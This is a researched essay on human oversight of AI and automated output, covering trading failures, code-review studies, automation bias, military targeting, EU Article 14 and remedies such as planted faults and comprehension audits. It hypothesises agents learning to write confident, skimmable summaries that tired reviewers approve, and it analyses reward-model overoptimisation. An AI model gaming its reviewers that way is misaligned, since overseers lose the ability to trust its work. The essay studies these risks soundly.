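The third view relies on output waiting until somebody accepts it. A draft contract binds nobody until the parties sign it, and a proposed change to a program does nothing until a developer adds it. But a trade, a payment or a new price can take effect as soon as a machine produces it. Whether output waits often depends on the permissions people have given the machine. The clothing shop's program could publish its listings directly on Monday and need an employee's approval for identical listings on Tuesday.

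Even where output needs approval, the people responsible can leave any output they can't check waiting, refuse it or let it through unread. Practice varies a good deal by field.

### Trades that take effect at once

On 6 May 2010 an American mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program started at 2:32 p.m., according to the report by the two US market regulators, which TraderPlanet quotes.

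The program was instructed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so volume was a reasonable proxy for how much the market could absorb. But that afternoon, fast automated traders were buying and quickly reselling contracts, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program sold faster. According to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of this size would normally take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

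At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices steadied, although the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By then the disorder had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their values moments before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). It recovered to close 348 points down, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

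The five-second pause was too short for anyone to review the market. It helped because it stopped trading long enough for other buyers, many of them also programs, to place new orders. A better objective would also have helped, since a program with a minimum price would have stopped selling by itself.

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its trading system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders set off an old function that the firm no longer used. While handling 212 small orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes.

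From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made it worse. An ordinary installation mistake, not a fault in the program's objective, badly harmed the firm because the program's output took effect faster than people could work out what was wrong.

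After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too sharply. In 2013 they began replacing these pauses with price bands, outside which a stock cannot trade, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. These *circuit breakers* limit how far prices can move before people have time to react. They do much less to stop a firm from buying enormous numbers of shares at nearly normal prices, and many of Knight's 154 stocks moved too little to trigger a pause. Since 2011, another rule has required brokers to apply limits to their own orders before these reach the market. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

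In both cases, the trades beyond what people could check went through, and no number of reviewers would have stopped them. A pause, a price band or a cap limited the damage without anyone reading the trades.

### Software inside a company

Software developers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the program. This gives a company an obvious point to stop unread work.

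In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

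Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' most cautious estimate is that AI use raised the number by a factor of about 1.5. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The pull requests also became larger, so developers did not raise the count simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

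The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, this gives roughly the following numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
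| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewed many of these, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

Most of the surplus went through, but a little was delayed or rejected. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and the share of all pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The third view's critics would expect most of the surplus to go through, because the company both produced the changes and decided which ones to merge, and its chosen measure counted every merged change as a success.

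### What a revert rate cannot show

If the unread changes were much worse, we might expect developers to undo, or *revert*, more of them. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were reverts. They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is fairly good evidence that the company was not merging large amounts of code that broke immediately.

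A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. Developers revert a change only after noticing that something is wrong with it, and one way to notice is to read it. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice half of those faults soon enough to revert them, so they revert 1% of changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but developers notice only a quarter of the faults in time, they will still revert 1%. The revert rate can therefore stay the same while the share of changes with an unnoticed fault triples from 1% to 3%.

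Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays steady, the number of reverts grows as the total grows. Reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests. Revert counts also leave out some faults, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security hole may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it.

A more reassuring explanation is that the old reviews caught few serious faults, so the company lost little by giving some of them up. The revert rate can't distinguish this from people noticing a smaller share of the faults.

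### Open-source projects

In open-source software, anyone can read the code and often anyone can propose a change. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter studied. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the three quarters up to June 2026.

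Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and that share stayed steady. The share was usually about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. Review fell most clearly among 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in 2024, but the share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only continuously active projects.

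Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. The rate fell to 46% of its 2024 level for pull requests without detectable AI use and to 36% for those with it. If code output nearly tripled at the same time, the total number of comments may have risen slightly. Reviewers were probably working about as hard as before but spreading their attention over far more code. AI-written code may also take more lines to do the same thing, in which case the figures overstate the loss of attention.

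Review seems less strict elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Surprisingly, contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

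So in open source, some of the surplus took effect without review, especially from the highest-volume accounts, but formal review held up better than at the company with the doubling target.

### From code to products

Even merged code may not affect anyone if nobody releases or uses the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

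With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases shrank at each stage towards a finished product:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with this elasticity, where the two have equal weight at a single stage, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

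This supports the third view, and so does the evidence from app stores. The researchers tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps generally became more common, but total use of apps in the first three months after release did not increase in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience, which limits the harm they can do.

The slow growth in releases doesn't show that people read the code in them. If all the extra code had gone into releases, each would have contained about 13 times as much code as before, though some of it surely went into projects that never released anything, and some replaced earlier code. An existing product with millions of users can also change a great deal without a new app appearing. Surplus code could reach users much more easily through established products than through surplus projects, most of which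 still lacked users.

### Security flaws waiting for repair

After someone reports a security flaw, a developer still has to confirm it, write a patch and get people to install it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in some of the world's most important software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Patching flaws fast enough then replaced finding them as the hardest part of defending software.

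AI Agent Store (2026), an online news digest, reports that Anthropic's May update on the project described software maintainers asking for slower disclosure. They wanted fewer reports at a time because they did not have the staff to sort them and write patches.

Here the surplus waited, but waiting was less safe than it is for shop listings, because an unpatched flaw leaves the software open to attackers, who may find it with a similar model. Slower disclosure doesn't remove any flaws. It gives maintainers time to fix the worst ones first, which makes the software safer only if they would otherwise have been overwhelmed. Slow human uptake limits harm when the output itself is dangerous, but it prolongs the danger when the output is a warning.

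### Hypotheses waiting for experiments

A similar queue can form in science, with less immediate risk. If AI makes it easier to think of hypotheses but no easier to test them, the list of untested hypotheses will grow. Most will have to wait because each test takes time and money.

A longer list of proposed experiments is not necessarily a problem, since it may contain more that are worth doing. The main drawback is that a good idea may wait untested behind several bad ones. An untested idea can still have effects if somebody publishes it as a finding. Journals and preprint servers screen submissions, but they also receive more than they can check.

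### Office work at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August the AI agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything these agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

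The amount varied enormously between departments. The study assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for one person reading one week's output:

| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
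| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

The 424-hour estimate probably overstates how much people should check, because agents write a lot that nobody needs to read, such as progress notes and abandoned attempts. But it includes only reading time, and working out whether a piece of code is correct can take far longer than reading it once.

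Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. This gives the third view less support than it seems to, because an agent may be waiting for its next instruction, which the employee can give without reading the agent's last 5,000 words. The waiting also gives the company a large incentive to remove the human step, since the sessions would take a fifth of the time without it.

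Employees had trouble deciding what to look at first. One engineer, whom Hochstein quotes from the study, compared the agents to children who sound equally urgent whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. So staff built tools to monitor and sort the agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

The results still went into use quickly. Code commits per engineer reached about five times their December 2025 level. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that developers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code written by people. That is reassuring about obvious breakages, but it has the same limits as the other company's revert rate. Most of the surplus text probably went unread and had no effect, but a good part of the surplus code must have gone into use with little human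 reading.

### Refusing the surplus

Some maintainers have started to turn work away. *The Final Bottleneck* describes two open-source projects. Pi, a coding tool, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't trust, and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while. OpenClaw, an AI agent project, instead let its queue grow to more than 2,500 open pull requests.

A pull request that waits in a long queue can end up refused anyway. Other developers keep changing the program, so the proposed change eventually no longer fits, and its author may also have lost interest. Under Pi's rule, strangers at least learn straight away that nobody will read their work, but the rule also shuts out newcomers who might have become good contributors.

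Pi's maintainers can be strict because they lose little by refusing a stranger's code. The company with the doubling target had more to lose, since each change it held back made its results look worse. It could have capped pull requests per engineer, but that would have conflicted with its recent request for twice as many. To limit intake, a company would first have to stop rewarding volume, or reward reviewers for the changes they reject.

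A rule based on trust also lets trusted people submit as much as they like. The 42 high-volume accounts that Bodkin and colleagues identified each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, so the projects were willing to accept their work. These were also the accounts whose work people reviewed least.

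## How well people check when there is too much to check

At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the number of pull requests that human reviewers approved without comment nearly tripled. Some reviewers presumably read the change and found nothing wrong, but others may not have read it, and the record doesn't show which.

Counting rejections is a poor way to tell whether someone is checking carefully. Suppose 2% of the clothing shop's listings are faulty. A careful employee who catches 70% of faults will reject an average of 1.4 listings in a batch of 100, but in about one batch in four will reject none, the same as an employee who approves everything. To find out whether people still exercise judgement when they approve a machine's work, researchers have to run experiments using work whose faults the researchers already know.

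### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may check badly even when they try hard. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left an operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses skill, but needs more skill than usual when taking over, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

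She also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster or weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet designers often use the computer because they think human judgement isn't good enough for the task.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Airlines pay for pilots to rehearse failures in simulators. A firm that buys AI to save staff time has less reason to pay its staff to practise without it.

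### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People can adopt a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A related tendency is *anchoring*, in which people who see a machine's answer first keep their own too close to it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent working on a long task often stops to ask its user for permission, for example to delete a file or run a command. After many harmless requests, users may stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. To judge the fiftieth request properly, a user would have to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the next action might break, while also doing their own work.

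*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can last a long time before any failure reveals it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from a literature review and interviews with 14 experts that as agents prove useful, the people in charge of them review less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

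Some of this relaxation is sensible. An employee who has read 500 good listings for scarves has reason to expect the next one to be good. But those listings are very little evidence about whether a safety claim for infants' clothing is true, and an employee who is used to approving everything may not notice that a listing with such a claim is different.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak review could make later AI systems harder to review. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of good work, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Approval would then be a flawed proxy for correct work, much as clicks are for sales. They present this as a possibility and don't document a case.

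One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Authorising actions does seem harder, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores in decisions about releasing defendants before trial. They recruited 554 people online and asked them to estimate how likely each of 25 defendants was to fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Some participants were shown an algorithm's score, but they still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. The scores pushed their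 estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones.

The participants were not judges, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Still, the experiment shows that too much trust is only part of the problem, because the participants did depart from the machine's advice, but in the wrong cases.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a different failure among 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. In the shop, the equivalent would be an employee who checks a listing's spelling, price and photograph but never compares the word "waterproof" with the test certificate. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, and might make the employee more confident.

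Better displays may help people work faster without making them more accurate. The last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved is still useful because reviewers can check more output with the same accuracy. The extra confidence is a drawback if it makes people think they can check less.

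People were not thorough reviewers before AI. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), scientific peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. So when reviewers miss faults in AI's work, we can't assume AI has made them worse at reviewing.

### Time pressure and workload

Very few recent experiments vary how much people must check or how much time they have to check it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight has been about conventional AI, not agents.

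In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in front of them. In each round, they had limited time for half the images.

The AI system improved the experts' performance overall. But at a rate of about 7%, experts who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer after the system gave them bad advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved their estimates closer to the system's. Experts with more professional experience relied on the system less.

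Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. The clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially repeats, but the study found no effect of workload in itself. The danger for both clinicians and users of agents is that tired people choose whatever takes least effort, which for the clinicians was ignoring a reminder and for an agent's user is saying yes.

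These studies give some support to the idea that people check less well when rushed, but they don't establish how quickly the quality of checking falls. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review stops working as a check once output passes some multiple of review capacity. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers increasing amounts of an agent's work with known faults and measure what share of the faults they caught at each level.

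### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has plenty of time still needs to know the subject. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may no longer be able to spot a strategic omission.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people who are still learning. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to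 chance.

The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant, according to Anthropic's account of the study:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
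| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what the engineers would remember a year later.

Other trials found opposite average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In other trials it describes, with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who had asked for explanations or hints did better than those who had asked for finished answers. Since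 busy people have good reason to ask for finished answers, a firm that wants its staff to keep learning probably has to give them time to do so.

These trials all concern learning, but Bainbridge was mostly worried about experts losing skills they already had. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill could explain part of the fall.

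### Twenty seconds for each target

Some disturbing accounts of hurried approval come from war, where researchers can't run controlled experiments and most records are secret. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

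If the account is accurate, the check would stop a strike on a woman whom the system had wrongly marked, but not on a man whom it had confused with somebody else. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

The causes of a more recent disaster are also disputed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook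 India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can work on targets at once, and they may have prepared some in advance, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. More time might not have saved the school either. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer would have needed a newer source to compare it with, much as the people overseeing the coding agent needed a test they never ran.

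### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but it requires human oversight of AI in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The World Economic Forum notes that they must also be able to stay alert to automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

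The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 requires overseers to have the right abilities, but it doesn't limit how many decisions they may handle in a day. An overseer who understands automation bias and has a working stop button could still face 400 decisions a day with time to check only 100. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. The Act also doesn't list writing code at AI companies as a high-risk use, so Article 14 wouldn't cover the kind of review that has declined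 most visibly.

### Fewer approvals and earlier judgements

One remedy is to ask people for fewer, better-chosen approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents act freely within set limits, grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and leaving mechanical checks to machines. The shop, for example, could hold back only safety claims and large price cuts for approval.

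How much this reduces reviewing depends on how well the system picks out the cases that need a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work, but only 29.6% of the other's, to reach the same 76% reliability target. For 400 listings a day, that would be about 157 reviews against 118, both more than the shop's employees can manage. Firms already widely use limits and selective review, but there is little experimental evidence on whether people who handle fewer approvals catch a larger share of faults. If approvals become very rare, reviewers again face the problem of attention and practice that Bainbridge described.

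Another remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people. As a group, the designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation did. People liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies a reason not to offer them.

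*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people think about an AI system's plan before accepting its writing. How often people accepted faulty drafts varied between versions, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The wording of such prompts may matter less than researchers hoped, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

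An independent judgement also takes time. If an employee has to write a product description before seeing the program's version, the program saves the shop no time. The method makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions, such as whether a medical scan shows a tumour.

A cheaper way to keep reviewers alert is to plant known faults in the work, as airport security software does when it adds pictures of weapons to X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted faults should take a break, change tasks or retrain. The shop's owner could also use planted faults to estimate *d*, the share of faults that reviewers catch, which can't be worked out from approval rates. If employees found 35 of 50 planted faults, the owner could be about 95% confident that they were catching between 56% and 81% of faults of that kind. The estimate wouldn't cover kinds of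 faults that nobody thought to plant.

Making people answer for their decisions may help too. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) gave students and airline pilots simulated flying tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. But these participants may have been more conscientious to begin with, so a manager might not get the same result by telling staff they are accountable. At Starbucks Korea, some people evidently signed the form without opening the attachments.

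### Testing whether people understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum standard for overseers, the *cognitive integrity threshold*. An overseer must be able to find errors in a plausible answer, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognise when the work should stop. They don't need to be able to do the whole job. A doctor, for example, wouldn't have to make every diagnosis without AI, but would have to notice when the evidence contradicts one.

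Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these abilities regularly without AI assistance, for instance by asking doctors to review charts that contain deliberate errors. If overseers fail, they say, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the overseers' role or give responsibility to somebody who can exercise it. They argue that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they don't measure where the threshold lies or whether the collapse is sudden. The tests would be useful even if understanding declined gradually, but institutions would then have to decide how much understanding was enough.

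Bodkin and colleagues propose making this idea a rule for AI companies through *comprehension audits*. Outside auditors would select a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it in detail. They would then question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, like a thesis examination. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

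The group would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. Each important part would need to be understood by at least one member, but nobody would need to understand all of them. The group would also have to know the results well, but wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. A group could pass even if it had made scientific misjudgements, because those would not count as failures of understanding.

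After a failure, the company would have to pause development of the work and the releases that depend on it until the team fixed the problem. Missing the meeting would lead to the same pause until the meeting took place. A gap in a less critical part would lead to a conditional pass with a deadline. To discourage cramming, auditors would give little notice and ask what the team had understood when it approved the work. The company would not be allowed to punish individuals for failing.

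Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried these audits. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding a failure if one piece of work in ten would fail. Because the pilot would impose no binding pauses, it could test whether auditors agree with one another but not whether a company would stop work when told to. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours for each piece of work. Because each audit would take so long, audits could cover only a small sample, and most of their effect would have to come from people preparing in case they were audited.

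## Does harder optimisation make unchecked output worse?

Audits and reviews can cover only part of the work, so the quality of the unchecked part matters a lot. The clothing shop example used a fixed 2% share of faulty changes, however hard the program optimised. The share may stay fixed for slips such as a wrong size. But some faults help a listing attract clicks, and a program that searches harder will find more of those.

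### Random faults and selected faults

Suppose the program drafts several wordings for each listing and publishes the one that would attract the most clicks. Of the wordings it drafts, 2% make a false claim, and these always attract more clicks than honest ones. If the program drafts one wording per listing, 2% of the published listings are false. If it drafts ten, the chance that at least one is false, and so gets published, is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18%. With 100 drafts, 87% of the published listings are false. This increase comes only from choosing among more drafts. Each draft is no more likely to be false than before, and the program publishes the same number of listings, so the employees have no more to read.

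The false claims are *selected faults*, which get through because they raise the score, while a wrong size is a *random fault*, unrelated to the score.

Selecting from more drafts also makes automated checks less effective. Suppose the shop adds a filter that removes 90% of false wordings before the program picks a winner. With 100 drafts, the share of false listings falls from 87% to 18%. But if the program writes 1,000 drafts, the share rises back to 86%, and the filter can't detect any of the remaining false claims.

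Employees who read a random sample of these listings would soon notice the false claims, because they are now so common. Sampling works here because the program isn't optimising for the employees' approval. If it were, the remaining faults would tend to be ones employees overlook, and reading more listings would help much less.

In the formula for escaped faults, selection can therefore raise *f*, the share of changes that are faulty, and lower *d*, the share of faults that a review catches. Suppose *f* doubles to 4% and *d* halves to 35%. At 400 changes a day, of which employees review 100, escaped faults rise from 6.6 to 14.6. At 80 changes a day, all of which they review, escaped faults rise from about 0.5 to 2.1. The proportional increase is larger when employees review every change, because reviews had been catching a larger share of all faults.

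### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

To train a chatbot, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and then optimise the chatbot to score highly on that model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this optimisation can go before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

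They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, they generated *n* answers from the language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they gradually trained the language model itself to get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the gold score is approximately

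*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly over-optimisation drags it back. The best-of-*n* curve stops rising when its slope, *α* − 2*βd*, reaches zero, so it peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With made-up values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the peak is at *d* = 2:

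| Answers to choose from | *d* | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for a similar gain, so *d* isn't a fair way to compare the two methods.

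The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If true quality and the proxy's errors both follow bell curves, true quality keeps rising as optimisation gets harder, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly happens when optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might be better within the range of lengths in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding extra length well beyond the point where it helps.

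Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, and a more capable language model didn't increase it. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against the simple claim that more capable systems exploit a flawed measure more, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

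The gold model also made the problem easier than it is in practice. It defined true quality, so the experiment left out any difference between the answers people prefer and the answers that serve them well.

### How much optimisation a measure can bear

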